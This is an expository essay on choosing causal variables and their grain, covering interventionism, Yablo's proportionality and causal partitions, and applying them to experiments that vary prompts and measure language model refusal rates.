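# Choosing Variables and Grain in Causal Descriptions of Model Behavior

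## How causal claims about a model depend on the variables chosen

To learn why a language model (a program trained to continue text) behaves as it does, researchers often change something in the prompt and record what happens to the reply. The result is usually a causal claim, such as that flattering wording makes the model more agreeable or that a mention of medicine makes it more cautious. Any such claim depends on how the researchers define the cause and the effect. In the first example, they must decide which wording counts as flattering and which replies count as agreeable. Under other definitions, the same model answering the same prompts can support a different claim, and sometimes the opposite one.

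Philosophers and statisticians call the question of which variables a causal description should use the problem of variable choice. A variable is a feature that can take different values, such as the tone of a prompt or whether the model refuses. The problem is older than language models, and most of the theory developed around medicine and the social sciences. Much of that theory rests on an account of causation called interventionism, which the philosopher James Woodward did most to develop.

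### What "X causes Y" means

According to interventionism, if X causes Y, then changing X in the right way is a way of changing Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* uses a barometer to show why it matters what counts as "the right way". Low air pressure makes the needle fall and also brings the storm. Someone who sees the needle fall can therefore infer that a storm is more likely, unless they pushed the needle down themselves.

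The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation that distinguishes observing a variable from setting it. P(storm | needle = low) is the probability of a storm given that a barometer needle reads low. P(storm | do(needle = low)) is the probability of a storm when someone sets the needle to low. The first is higher than the ordinary chance of a storm, but the second equals it, so the needle does not cause storms.

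An intervention, in Woodward's sense, is a change to X that meets four conditions. It alone fixes the value of X, overriding X's usual causes. It affects Y only through X. Nothing that causes the intervention also affects Y by another route, and the intervention leaves the other causes of Y unchanged. Experiments most easily break the second condition. Patients given a useless pill may recover because they expect to, in which case the recovery comes from being given a pill and not from the drug. Similarly, rewriting a request to make it polite usually makes it longer, and if length affects the reply, the rewriting was not an intervention on politeness.

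In *The Proportionality of Common Sense Causal Claims*, McDonald says that X causes Y if and only if there are some background circumstances in which an intervention on X alone would change Y. The size of the effect is the difference between the average value of Y under one setting of X and under another. If a model refuses 30 percent of requests under do(tone = blunt) and 10 percent under do(tone = polite), the effect of the change in tone is 20 percentage points.

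The definition takes X and Y as given, but causal claims can depend greatly on which variables are chosen. Suppose a hallway lamp has one switch upstairs and another downstairs, and is lit when exactly one switch is up. People leave the downstairs switch up half the time, at random. Three visitors can describe this wiring correctly and still make different causal claims. The first records only the upstairs switch and the lamp, and finds that the switch has no effect on average, because the lamp is lit half the time whether the switch is set to "up" or "down". The second also records the downstairs switch and holds it fixed, and finds that the upstairs switch completely controls the lamp. The third uses the variable "whether the two switches agree" and finds that agreement always makes the hallway dark.

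Suppose a language model refuses 10 percent of a set of bluntly worded borderline requests. Adding "please" lowers the rate to 4 percent, but opening with a long apology for asking raises it to 25 percent, perhaps because people apologize before asking for things they should not have. If one team defines politeness as saying "please" and another defines it as apologizing, they will report opposite effects of politeness on refusals. Using a separate variable for each kind of wording removes the conflict.

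### Total cholesterol

*Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (Spirtes and Scheines, 2004) gives the standard example of this problem. In its hypothetical case, researchers believe that high cholesterol causes heart disease and recommend diets that lower it. They don't know that total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds, LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it. A person with a medium total could have high LDL and low HDL, or low LDL and high HDL.

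| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 |

Setting a person's total cholesterol to medium can lower or raise their risk of heart disease, depending on how a doctor does it. In an example from Spirtes and Scheines, 20 percent of people have high HDL and 40 percent have high LDL, independently of each other, and the average risk is about 0.48. The risk becomes 0.1 if the doctor reaches medium total cholesterol with high HDL, and 0.8 with high LDL. Spirtes and Scheines call such a manipulation ambiguous because fixing the variable does not fix the underlying variables that affect the outcome.

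They consider four possible answers to the question of what effect do(total = medium) has. One can give the whole range, 0.1 or 0.8; assign probabilities to the two routes and average over them; say "can't tell"; or give a single number with no hint that it is one of several. The last answer is misleading, and it is the one a randomized trial gives. If a share q of the participants reach the medium level through LDL, the trial will report a risk of 0.1 + 0.7q, which is 0.24 for a drug with q = 0.2 and 0.73 for a drug with q = 0.9. Even if both trials were large and perfectly randomized, neither trial's data would show that the result depended on the choice of drug.

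In experiments on language models, randomizing which prompts receive the polite wording protects against many errors, and a model can answer a hundred thousand prompts overnight, so the error bars will be tiny. Neither helps if "polite" covers two features with opposite effects. The experiment will then precisely estimate the effect of whatever mixture of the two its designers happened to write.

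Whether a variable that combines several causes is a good one depends on the effect under study. Spirtes and Scheines change the numbers in their example so that the risk of heart disease is 0.1 at low total cholesterol, 0.3 at medium and 0.8 at high. The doctor can still set the total to medium in two ways, but both now give the same risk, so the effect on heart disease is determinate. Similarly, setting the two light switches to agree leaves the hallway dark whether both are up or both are down. But another illness in the example depends on HDL alone, striking 90 percent of people with high HDL and 20 percent of those with low. Setting total cholesterol to medium has no definite effect on that illness, because the two ways of doing it produce different HDL levels.

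### What makes a variable a good one

Halpern and Hitchcock, in *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011), hold that no set of variables is uniquely correct. An investigator can still give reasons for a choice, and a critic can give reasons against it, even when those reasons don't single out one set. Woodward proposed a list of such reasons in 2016, and four of them matter most for experiments on models.

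- A variable should be a well-defined target for intervention, so that an experimenter can say what setting it would consist in. "Contains the word *please*" passes this test easily, and "has a warm feel" does not until somebody spells it out.
- Setting the variable should have unambiguous effects. LDL meets this standard for heart disease in the first cholesterol example, where total cholesterol fails it.
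- It should be possible to set each variable independently of the others in the set. Total cholesterol, HDL and LDL cannot all appear as separate causes, because fixing any two of them settles the third.
- The relations between the variables should be stable, meaning that they survive changes in the background. An effect of "please" that shows up for cooking questions and disappears for legal ones is less useful than one that holds for both.

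Two further rules concern the values of a single variable. McDonald quotes Woodward's requirement that the values be mutually exclusive and adds that they should cover every relevant possibility. Sorting replies into "refuses" and "helps" breaks the first rule when a reply declines half of the request and answers the other half, and breaks the second when the model responds with a question.

Researchers disagree about how strictly to read the requirement that interventions be well defined. The epidemiologists Hernán and Taubman concluded that obesity has no defined effect on mortality, because a person's chance of dying depends on whether their weight changes through diet or through exercise. Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, objects that do(obesity = x) refers to a hypothetical minimal intervention that sets obesity to x, not to any particular method of changing it. On that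 reading, any benefits of exercise that come through other routes are not part of obesity's effect.

Dong (2022), in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, largely agrees with Pearl about obesity but thinks him too relaxed in general. Dong points out that when two studies of the same cause disagree, the problem may be the manipulation or the variable, and the two need different remedies. If the manipulation has side effects, the experimenter needs better controls. For example, if polite prompts are also longer, the experimenter can compare them with blunt prompts of the same length. Controls can't fix a variable that mixes several causes, so the experimenter has to choose a different variable. If "politeness" includes both apologies and "please", holding the apologies fixed while varying politeness only tests the effect of "please".

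The problem is harder when people disagree about what the variable is. Dong's example is race, which some accounts treat as partly biological and others as a matter of social position and upbringing. An intervention on race would change different things depending on the account. The same may well be true of words that people apply to a model's conduct, such as "honest" or "manipulative".

Dong thinks a mixed variable is sometimes worth keeping rather than splitting, because coarse variables are easier to measure, cover more cases and keep a causal model simple. *A model based approach to the problem of variable choice*, a later response to Woodward, also emphasizes practical limits. It would justify choices of variable by the measurements, data and modeling techniques available to scientists. With language models, an experimenter can vary a prompt in almost any way with almost no effort,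 but a person or another model has to read and label the replies. The temptation to settle for a crude category is therefore stronger for the effect than for the cause.

### Causal claims relative to a set of variables

A critic may feel that causation becomes a matter of taste if causal claims depend on the variables chosen. Woodward answers that X is a cause of Y outright if it meets the definition relative to some set of variables, known or unknown. Another defense accepts that causal claims are relative to the variables and argues that this is desirable.

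The argument uses a case in which two effects cancel. Exercise heats the body directly, but it also causes sweating, which cools the body, and over time the two effects roughly balance. If P is exercise, R is sweating and Q is temperature, with R = bP and Q = aP + cR, then Q = (a + bc)P. When a = −bc, Q does not depend on P. Exercise then does not cause a change in temperature relative to {P, Q}, because intervening on exercise alone would not produce one. It does relative to {P, Q, R}, because increasing exercise while holding sweating fixed would raise the temperature.

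On Woodward's outright notion of causation, exercise is a cause of temperature even for an investigator who has never heard of sweating. But that investigator could believe this and have no idea how to use it. If the point of causal knowledge is to say what would happen under an intervention, exercise should count as having no effect on temperature relative to {P, Q}. A further defense of this relativity is that an intervention has to come from outside the system it acts on, so somebody must first choose where to draw the line between the system and its surroundings. Once the line is drawn, what happens under an intervention is no longer a matter of choice, so the relativity doesn't allow people to believe whatever they like.

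This seems right for experiments on models, where effects can cancel out. A phrase in a prompt could make a model both more willing to help and more suspicious of the request, with no net change in how often it refuses. An experimenter who records only prompts and replies would correctly report no effect relative to those variables. Another who could hold the suspicion fixed inside the model would find that the phrase reduces refusals. The two reports contradict each other only if the experimenters leave out which variables they used.

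### Input features, behavioral categories and grain

An experimenter who studies a model's behavior chooses one variable for the cause and another for the effect. The cause variable is an input feature, such as the tone of the prompt, the name of the person in it, or the texture of a photograph. The effect variable is a behavioral category, which the experimenter defines by grouping outputs under a label such as "sycophantic" or "refuses".

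An effect can be badly defined, just as the cause was in the cholesterol example. Dong describes a study of the genetics of homosexuality that classed people as homosexual if they had ever had sex with someone of their own sex. Critics objected that such a mixed group could produce misleading associations with genes. A category of model behavior can be mixed in the same way. If "refuses" includes both replies that decline on principle and replies that plead ignorance, a change to the prompt may turn many of the first kind into the second without changing the refusal rate.

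Each variable also has a grain, which is how finely it divides the possibilities it covers. A variable for tone might have two values, polite and impolite, or it might have fifty. *Discovering Agents* (2022), a paper on finding agents in a system using causal models, warns that the coarseness of the variables may affect whether an agent is found at all. The best-known rule for setting the grain is Stephen Yablo's criterion of proportionality, by which a cause should have enough detail for its effect and no more.

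People usually take their variables from ordinary language, but a model may not divide things up the same way. It has learned to distinguish between inputs when the difference changes what it does, and between behaviors that can change separately, even if no word exists for these distinctions. A variable such as "polite" may match one of them, several, or none.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also look for such distinctions in the computation between prompt and reply, which they can read and alter. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, often thousands long, for every word or piece of a word. These numbers are the model's activations.

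One can treat such a list as the coordinates of a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction is a line in that space along which some feature varies. For example, polite prompts might lie toward one end and blunt prompts toward the other. A common way to find a direction is to average the activations for each group of prompts and subtract one average from the other.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a feature from a model's activations. If a probe can tell polite prompts from blunt ones, the activations contain that information. The model may not use it, just as a barometer can predict storms without causing them.

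Steering means changing a model's behavior by adding a direction to its activations while it runs. It is the internal counterpart of do(x), and it can violate the same conditions that rewriting a prompt can, because adding one direction may also change other features.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to break activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They then look at the texts that activate a feature and try to work out what it stands for. Unlike probing, this method doesn't require researchers to think of a feature in advance, though they still have to name the candidates it produces.

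## Yablo's criterion of proportionality and how to compute it

The philosopher Stephen Yablo introduced proportionality in 1992 and explained it with Sophie, a pigeon trained to peck at red things and nothing else. Sophie sees a scarlet tile and pecks. The tile is scarlet, red, and colored, so which of these properties caused her to peck? She would also have pecked at a crimson tile, so "scarlet" is too specific, but she would have ignored a blue tile, so "colored" is not specific enough.

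Philosophers call a general property a determinable, and a more specific way of having it a determinate. Scarlet is a determinate of red, and red is a determinate of colored. Proportionality is a rule for choosing how specific the properties in a causal description should be.

### Yablo's definitions

Yablo's own interest was in minds. When a person in pain winces, their brain state seems to guarantee the wince without any help from the pain. Yablo argues in *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations* that the pain may still be the better candidate for the cause. The same pain could have come about through slightly different brain activity. If the person would still have winced in that case, the exact brain state is too specific, just as scarlet is for Sophie.

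His definitions rest on the idea that one possible cause can screen off another. For an effect E:

- C screens off D from E if E would still have happened had C occurred without D.
- C is enough for E if C screens off all of its determinates.
- C is required for E if none of its determinables screens it off.
- C is proportional to E if it is both enough and required.

Scarlet is enough for the peck, because Sophie would have pecked whichever shade of scarlet the tile had. But scarlet is not required, because red screens it off. If the tile had been red without being scarlet, she would still have pecked. If the tile had been colored without being red, she would not have pecked, so colored does not screen off red and is not enough. Red is both enough and required, because it screens off scarlet, crimson and every other shade of red, and colored does not screen it off.

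Touborg (2022) notes in *Relativizing proportionality to a domain of events* that Yablo originally counted C as "enough" if the effect did not require anything more specific than C. The definition above is stricter, but Touborg can think of no case where the difference matters.

These definitions compare a property only with more general and more specific versions of itself. Yablo also considers dropping that limit, so that a cause would have to screen off every rival and no rival could screen it off. As a rough estimate, he gives each of these conditions an even chance of holding for any pair of candidates. A candidate then meets both conditions against one rival with probability 1/4, and against all n − 1 rivals with probability (1/4)ⁿ⁻¹. If the candidates are treated as independent, the chance that none qualifies is (1 − (1/4)ⁿ⁻¹)ⁿ, which is 56 percent for two candidates and 98 percent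 for five, so the rule would leave most effects without a cause.

Proportionality can therefore help an experimenter choose between "polite" and "says *please*" as the cause of a model's reply, because saying "please" is one way of being polite. It doesn't help them choose between politeness and length, because neither is a version of the other.

### Grouping inputs by their effects

Sophie either pecks or doesn't, but a language model may refuse a request on one run and answer it on the next, so an experimenter needs a version of the criterion that works with probabilities. One came from computer vision research. *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2014) asked what about an image makes a person, an animal or a machine respond to it in a certain way. An image is a large collection of pixels that nobody has sorted beforehand into features such as "contains a red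 light".

Their solution is to sort whole images by their effects. Let Y be the behavior, and let x1 and x2 be two images. The images belong in the same group exactly when

p(Y | do(x1)) = p(Y | do(x2)).

Two images belong to the same group if showing one would make the behavior as likely as showing the other. If the behavior Y has more than two values, both images must give each value the same probability. This grouping is the causal partition, and the visual cause of the behavior is the variable that records which group an image belongs to.

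The *do* is essential, as it was for the barometer. In an example from the same paper, a hidden coin flip decides whether the image contains a vertical bar, and also makes the behavior more likely through a route that bypasses the image. A separate coin flip decides whether the image contains a horizontal bar, which affects the behavior. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the behavior has a baseline probability of 0.1, that heads on the first coin adds 0.3, and that a horizontal bar adds 0.4.

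| Bars in the image | Probability of the behavior if one finds this image | Probability if one sets this image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Vertical only | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| Horizontal only | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| Both | 0.8 | 0.65 |

Someone who only observes the images will sort them into four groups. An experimenter who draws the bars by hand does not affect the hidden coin, so the coin adds 0.15 on average whatever the image shows. The experimenter therefore finds only two groups, images with a horizontal bar and images without one.

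Chalupka and colleagues prove that the two groupings almost always fit together in this way. The causal partition may merge groups with different predictive probabilities, but it doesn't split any of them, so researchers can learn much of it from existing data and run fewer experiments. The exceptions depend on exact coincidences. If the coin and the horizontal bar each added 0.4, the behavior would have probability 0.5 given either an image with only a vertical bar or an image with only a horizontal bar, although the two images have different effects on the behavior.

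A language model's reply depends only on the text it receives and on randomness in choosing words, so a complete prompt gives the same reply probabilities whether an experimenter finds it in existing data or writes it. The distinction between finding and writing prompts matters when the experimenter describes them only by a feature, such as whether they contain an apology. In prompts from real users, apologies may tend to come with risky requests, in which case the refusal rate for apologetic prompts will overstate the effect of apologizing.

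### The coarsest variable with determinate effects

Fang and Zhang, in *Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation*, show that the causal partition is a version of Yablo's criterion. They connect the two through Spirtes and Scheines's ambiguous manipulations, such as setting total cholesterol to medium. If a value c of a variable C covers several specific inputs, then do(C = c) can have several effects, one for each input:

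p(Y | do(C = c)) = { p(Y | do(x)) : x is one of the inputs that c covers }.

When every input gives the same probability, this set has one member, and the effect of c is determinate. For medium cholesterol, the set was {0.1, 0.8}.

Having a determinate effect is equivalent to being "enough", restated for probabilities. If c is enough, it screens off every more specific value, including those that cover just one input. Each input under c must then have the same effect as c, so the effect of c is determinate. Conversely, if all the inputs under c have the same effect, so does any smaller group of them, and c screens off every such group.

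In Fang and Zhang's definition, Yablo's demand that a cause be required becomes a preference for coarser variables. A variable is proportional to Y if all its values have determinate effects on Y and no coarser version of it has this property. For a given set of inputs and a given behavior, only one way of dividing the whole set qualifies, the causal partition. They apply this to Sophie by giving each color a hue from 0 to 360 degrees. She pecks with probability 1 at every red hue and probability 0 at every other hue, so the proportional variable has two values, red and not red.

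The test applies to all the values of a variable, including any that an experimenter might think of as "everything else". In the variable "scarlet or not scarlet", scarlet has a determinate effect on Sophie, but "not scarlet" covers both crimson, which she pecks at, and cyan, which she ignores. The first value is too specific and the second is too general. An experiment has the same defect if it compares one carefully written type of prompt with a loose assortment of others.

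### Why the coarser claim is more informative

Among variables with determinate effects, the finer ones are as accurate as the coarsest, so preferring the coarsest needs a separate justification. Fang and Zhang justify it with a theorem they call "determinate causes sink down".

They count X as a determinate cause of Y if all the values of X have determinate effects on Y and at least two of those effects differ. A variable X′ is a refinement of X if each value of X′ is a more specific version of some value of X, and each value of X has at least one such version in X′. The theorem is that if X is a determinate cause of Y, so is every refinement of X.

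The proof has two steps. First, each value of X′ falls under some value of X, and all the inputs covered by that value of X have the same effect on Y. The value of X′ covers only some of those inputs, so its effect is also determinate and is the same as that of the X value. Second, X has two values with different effects, and each has a more specific version in X′ with the same effect, so X′ also has two values with different effects. Therefore X′ is a determinate cause of Y.

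A refinement may leave some possibilities out, so the theorem also covers the variable "scarlet or cyan", which critics have used to challenge proportionality. If "red or not red" is a determinate cause of Sophie's pecking, then so are "scarlet or cyan" and "crimson or amber". The converse doesn't hold, because a pigeon that pecked only at scarlet would also distinguish scarlet from cyan, but its response to red would depend on the shade.

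The claim about red is therefore more informative in a strict sense, because it entails the narrower claims and they don't entail it. Although "scarlet" describes the tile more specifically than "red" does, adding detail to the condition of a general claim makes the claim weaker. For example, "the match is off if it rains on a Tuesday" is weaker than "the match is off if it rains", because it doesn't cover rain on other days.

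The argument assumes that a causal claim implies determinate effects, and Fang and Zhang accept that one could drop this assumption. They also don't apply the argument to long explanations that describe a mechanism. An account of how a model's activations produce a refusal might be worth having even if one feature of the prompt predicts refusals equally well.

### A constructed example with six requests

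Suppose a chatbot receives requests about medicine, law and chemistry. Some ask for a personal recommendation, such as which of two drugs to take, and others ask for general information, such as how the two drugs work. This gives six kinds of request. Researchers send each kind many times and record how often the chatbot declines. The example and its numbers are invented.

| Topic | Personal recommendation | General information |
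|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Law | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Chemistry | 0.9 | 0.1 |

A team that suspects the chatbot is cautious about medicine might choose topic as its variable. But do(topic = medicine) has no determinate effect, because the chatbot declines a medical request with probability 0.9 if it asks for a recommendation and 0.1 if it doesn't. The team's result will therefore depend on its mixture of prompts. If a share r of the prompts on a topic ask for recommendations, the chatbot will decline a share 0.1 + 0.8r of all prompts on that topic. Suppose three quarters of the team's medical prompts ask for recommendations, but only a quarter of its legal prompts do. The chatbot will then decline 70 percent of the medical prompts and 30 percent of the legal ones. Topic makes no difference to whether the chatbot declines, but the team may well conclude from these figures that medicine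 makes it cautious.

Another team notices that the chatbot declines to recommend drugs, and chooses the variable "asks for a medical recommendation or not". Asking for a medical recommendation has a determinate effect, a decline rate of 0.9. In Yablo's terms, it is enough for declining but not required, because a request for a legal recommendation would have had the same result. The other value, "not a medical recommendation", combines two kinds of request that the chatbot usually declines with three that it usually answers. If the team samples these five kinds equally, it will measure a decline rate of 0.42 for this value. It will report that asking for a medical recommendation raises the rate by 48 percentage points, without discovering that asking for a legal one has the same effect.

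The variable "asks for a recommendation or not" has determinate effects of 0.9 and 0.1. The only coarser variable puts all six kinds of request in one group, and that group has no determinate effect. So "asks for a recommendation" is proportional, and its effect is 80 percentage points whatever the mixture of topics.

There are 203 ways to divide six things into groups. In 25 of them, no group mixes recommendations with information, so every group has a determinate effect. Each set of three can be divided in five ways, which gives 5 × 5 = 25. The proportional variable is the coarsest of the 25. Because it is a determinate cause, the other 24 are too, by the sinking-down theorem.

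To find the grouping in a real experiment, researchers would estimate the rate for each kind of input and merge the kinds whose rates are equal. Estimated rates are rarely exactly equal, so the researchers first have to decide which differences are real. With 100 runs of each request, the standard error on a true rate of 0.9 is 0.03, so observed rates of 0.87 and 0.92 would be no reason to keep two kinds apart.

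As with total cholesterol, the proportional variable depends on the effect. Suppose the chatbot suggests seeing a doctor in 80 percent of its replies to medical requests, whether or not it declines, and never does so on other topics. For that behavior the proportional variable is "medical or not". If the researchers record both behaviors together, they need four groups: medical recommendations, other recommendations, medical information and other information.

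New inputs can also change the grouping. If the chatbot declined 40 percent of requests for a recommendation on behalf of a character in a novel, "asks for a recommendation" would no longer have a determinate effect, and the researchers would have to divide it.

### Three readings of the criterion

Most people who hear about Sophie prefer "red" to "scarlet", but philosophers disagree about what is wrong with "scarlet". *Proportionality in Causation, Part I*, a survey of the theories, sorts their answers by whether they take proportionality to affect a causal claim's truth, its value as an explanation, or how apt it is to say.

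On the strictest view, a cause must be proportional to its effect, so the tile's being scarlet did not make Sophie peck. The survey finds that philosophers often discuss this view but seldom hold it, and names Christian List, Peter Menzies and Michael Strevens as prominent exceptions. List and Menzies would say that red causes the peck because, in all relevantly similar situations, Sophie pecks if the tile is red and doesn't if it isn't. Scarlet fails their test because she might peck at a tile that isn't scarlet. Jäger, in *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation* (2021), proposes a replacement that is closer to Yablo's original idea and still allows the properties studied by sciences such as psychology to be causes.

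It is unclear whether Yablo holds the strict view. The survey says people mistakenly attribute it to him, and quotes him as saying that the more proportional of two candidates is "normally" preferable, but Fang and Zhang do attribute it to him. In the paper on minds and brains, Yablo writes that c causes e "only if" it meets his conditions, which is the strict view. But he introduces the principle by saying that we want causes to be proportional "as far as possible", and concludes only that pain is a better candidate than the brain state. He seems to have wanted to state the idea strictly and apply it more loosely.

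Touborg defends a version of the truth reading that fits how people ordinarily talk about causes. Suppose a platform collapses under any weight above 1,000 kilograms, and somebody puts 1,600 kilograms on it. Saying that the weight's being 1,600 kilograms caused the collapse sounds fine until someone suggests that its being more than 1,000 kilograms did. According to Touborg, this is because a causal claim is true or false relative to the events under consideration. The claim about 1,600 kilograms is true as long as those events include nothing more general, and false once they do. Similarly, "asking for a medical recommendation makes the chatbot decline" could be true in a study confined to medicine and false in one that also covered recommendations in general.

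James Woodward and Brad Weslake treat proportionality as a matter of how good an explanation is. On an interventionist definition, scarlet does cause the peck, because replacing the scarlet tile with a green one would prevent it. In *Proportionality*, Woodward distinguishes claims that report a nonexistent dependence from claims that omit a real one. "Sophie pecked because the tile was colored" is false, since it implies that she would peck at any color. "Sophie pecked because the tile was scarlet" is true but omits that she would peck at other shades of red. A claim can omit more or less, so proportionality comes in degrees. Fang and Zhang likewise treat proportionality as a virtue that an explanation may have to trade for others.

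Thomas Bontly and Cei Maslen hold that the preference for "red" comes from how people talk. Bontly relies on the philosopher Paul Grice's rule that speakers should say as much as the conversation needs and no more. Someone who mentions that the tile was scarlet falsely suggests that the shade mattered, even though the claim itself may be true. Maslen objects that the more specific claim isn't always the more informative one, since "red" tells the listener that any shade would have done. The sinking-down theorem supports this objection, at least for listeners who already know that the tile was scarlet. Maslen instead argues that a causal claim contrasts the cause with some alternative, and that "scarlet" wrongly suggests a contrast with other reds instead of with other colors.

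How much ordinary speakers care about proportionality is an empirical question. Woodward knew of only one set of experiments that bears on it, published in 2000 by Lien and Cheng, who found that considerations of this kind strongly influenced people's judgments.

On all of these views, "asks for a recommendation" is the better variable for the chatbot. They differ on whether the team that reported an effect of asking for medical recommendations said something false, true but incomplete, or true but misleading. Woodward's reading fits experiments on models best, because the interventionist definition already counts asking for a medical recommendation as a cause. The team has found a real effect, and the next thing to try is a legal question.

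## Objections to proportionality and the case for losing some detail

Critics of proportionality have constructed variables that nobody would want to use but that seem to pass its test at least as well as "red" does for Sophie's pecking. The criterion also has a more practical problem in experiments on language models, because it merges two kinds of request only if the model refuses them at exactly the same rate, which hardly ever happens.

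### Scarlet or cyan

Woodward (2010) proposed a version of proportionality for variables. The values of the cause should give accurate information about when each value of the effect occurs, and every change in the cause should go with a change in the effect. Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, objects that a variable with only the values scarlet and cyan meets both conditions. The pigeon Sophie pecks at scarlet and ignores cyan, so the two colors match the two behaviors one to one, just as "red" and "not red" do.

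A critic can define a two-valued variable like this for any event. One value is the exact situation that preceded the event, in as much detail as one likes, and the other is an equally exact one that would have prevented it. If such a variable does at least as well as "red or not red" by Woodward's standard, the standard gives no reason to prefer general causes to very specific ones. An experiment that compares a model's replies to two fixed prompts uses a variable of this kind.

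Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, answers by appealing to the purpose of explanation, which for an interventionist is to identify changes that would have altered the outcome. Someone who knows that any color other than red would have prevented the peck already knows that turning the tile cyan would have prevented it. They also know that blue or green would have done the same, and that crimson would have made no difference.

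Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, accepts that his earlier version of proportionality fails and replaces it. Among true causal claims, he now prefers those that more fully represent what the effect depends on, and "scarlet or cyan" leaves out every other color. Fang and Zhang reach the same conclusion with less revision. The causal partition alone can't be used to rank a variable that omits most colors, but their sinking-down theorem covers such variables, so the claim about red entails the claim about scarlet and cyan.

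These replies succeed. The difference between two fixed prompts is a real effect, but a true claim about the feature that separates them also applies to many other pairs.

### Different causes with the same effect

Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober argued against proportionality in 2012 with a numerical example. Suppose Y is a function of X that equals 6 only when X is 3 or 22. If a cause may contain no more detail than its effect needs, then X = 3 did not cause Y = 6, because X = 22 would also have produced it. But it seems absurd to deny that X = 3 was the cause.

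Woodward agrees, and thinks the case equally damaging to his own rule that every change in the cause should change the effect. His new version of proportionality drops that rule. The drawback is that proportionality now permits coarse variables without requiring them. For example, a long table that lists every shade and records whether Sophie pecks at it represents everything that "red or not red" does, so by the new standard it is just as good, though less concise. Blanchard is not convinced that the numerical case justifies giving up the preference for "red" over the long table.

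Fang and Zhang find Shapiro and Sober's attack on proportionality a little ironic. In 2007 Shapiro and Sober had noticed that if a coarse variable makes a difference to an effect, some finer variable does too, which is half of the argument for preferring coarse variables. Fang and Zhang extend that argument to claims that name a contrast. For example, if Sophie pecked because the food was red rather than another color, it follows that she pecked because it was scarlet rather than cyan.

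This answers the objection that preferring coarse variables is unjustified, but "3 or 22" is still an odd thing to call a cause. Suppose a model refuses 20 percent of requests that are 50 words long, a larger share of medium-length requests, and 20 percent again at 900 words. The causal partition puts the shortest and longest requests in one group. This grouping is harmless for predicting refusals, but a researcher who wants to know how length matters should keep the full curve of refusal rate against length.

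### Red, tickled or fed

The replies about scarlet and cyan rely on the assumption that a variable is better if it covers more possibilities. Franklin-Hall also objects to this assumption. Suppose Sophie also pecks when someone feeds her, tickles her chin or electrically stimulates her cerebellum. We could then define a variable that is "yes" if any of these things happens or she sees a red target, and "no" otherwise. This variable matches her pecking one to one and covers situations that "red or not red" leaves out. By the reasoning used to prefer red to scarlet, it should be a better cause than red.

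Scientists don't usually explain an effect by citing a disjunction of its possible causes. If rabbits become scarce after foxes multiply, an ecologist mentions the increase in foxes, not "an increase in foxes, a flood, or an outbreak of disease."

Franklin-Hall considers whether stability could rule such variables out. The link from red to pecking requires enough light and a working optic nerve, and the link from food to pecking might require moving air to carry the smell. The lumped variable needs all these background conditions at once, so its link to pecking fails more easily. But a critic can build the conditions into the variable: "a red target in good light with a working optic nerve, or food in moving air, or...". The resulting variable is perfectly stable and covers every possibility, but it tells us little more than that Sophie pecked because she was in a situation that makes her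 peck.

Blanchard replies that the lumped claim is not strictly more informative than the claim about red. On the day in question, Sophie saw a red tile and nobody tickled or fed her, so changing only the tile's color would have prevented the peck. The claim about red includes this fact, but the lumped claim does not, because setting the lumped variable to "no" means controlling the tickling and feeding as well. Blanchard proposes that covering more possibilities counts in a variable's favor only when the added possibilities exclude the ones it already covers. Scarlet and crimson meet this condition because a tile can't be both at once, but tickling does not, because Sophie can see red while someone tickles her.

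This does not yet rank the two claims, so Blanchard adds that the lumped claim leaves open whether Sophie pecked because of a tickle. It therefore suggests that preventing a tickle might have stopped her, when doing so would have changed nothing.

Fang and Zhang call Blanchard's distinction "bogus" because one can redefine the lumped variable as "red food, or tickling without red food", which makes the two possibilities mutually exclusive. They argue instead that proportionality depends on the space of possibilities the investigator has chosen. If that space includes tickling, they accept that the lumped variable is more proportional. The story of Sophie seems to leave out tickling, so only colors vary and "red" is the proportional choice.

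Their criticism works against Blanchard's wording but less well against the idea behind it, because an experimenter can take away the red food and leave open whether anyone tickles Sophie, however one describes the tickling. Their concession also has a drawback, since it leaves the hard part of the problem to whoever picks the possibilities.

Woodward argues that color and tickling are separate variables because they can be controlled separately, so that every combination of their values is possible, whereas scarlet and cyan are values of one variable because a tile can't have both colors. A causal model should therefore have separate arrows to pecking from color, tickling and stimulation. Such a model can represent how blindfolding Sophie breaks the link from color but leaves the others intact. A model that lumps the three into one variable can't, so it represents less of what pecking depends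 on. Blanchard sees this argument as a complement to his own reply, since Woodward is concerned with general causal claims and Blanchard with explanations of single events.

This reply is the most useful one for experiments on models. Suppose the chatbot also declines 90 percent of requests that contain an insult, whatever else they ask. If the set of prompts includes insults, the causal partition will group insulting requests for information with polite requests for recommendations. That grouping correctly records which prompts have the same effect. But a developer might train the chatbot to ignore insults without changing how it treats requests for recommendations, and describing the result would require separate variables for insults and requests for recommendations.

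### Naturalness and cohesion

Other philosophers want a general restriction on which variables may count as causes. Yablo has suggested weighing proportionality against naturalness, a notion from David Lewis. A property is natural to the extent that it marks a real division in the world, which "red, tickled or fed" presumably does not.

*Proportionality in Causation, Part II*, a survey of problems for the theory, questions whether naturalness gives the right results. "Socrates died because he drank hemlock" seems at least as good as "Socrates died because he drank some poison", yet it isn't clear that drinking poison is any less natural. Another example is a pigeon trained to peck at red and yellow. Suppose physicists discover that all red or yellow objects, and no others, reflect a special kind of photon, which the pigeon's eye can't tell from other photons. "Red or yellow" would turn out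 to be a fairly natural property, but the discovery would not make it a better explanation of the pecking.

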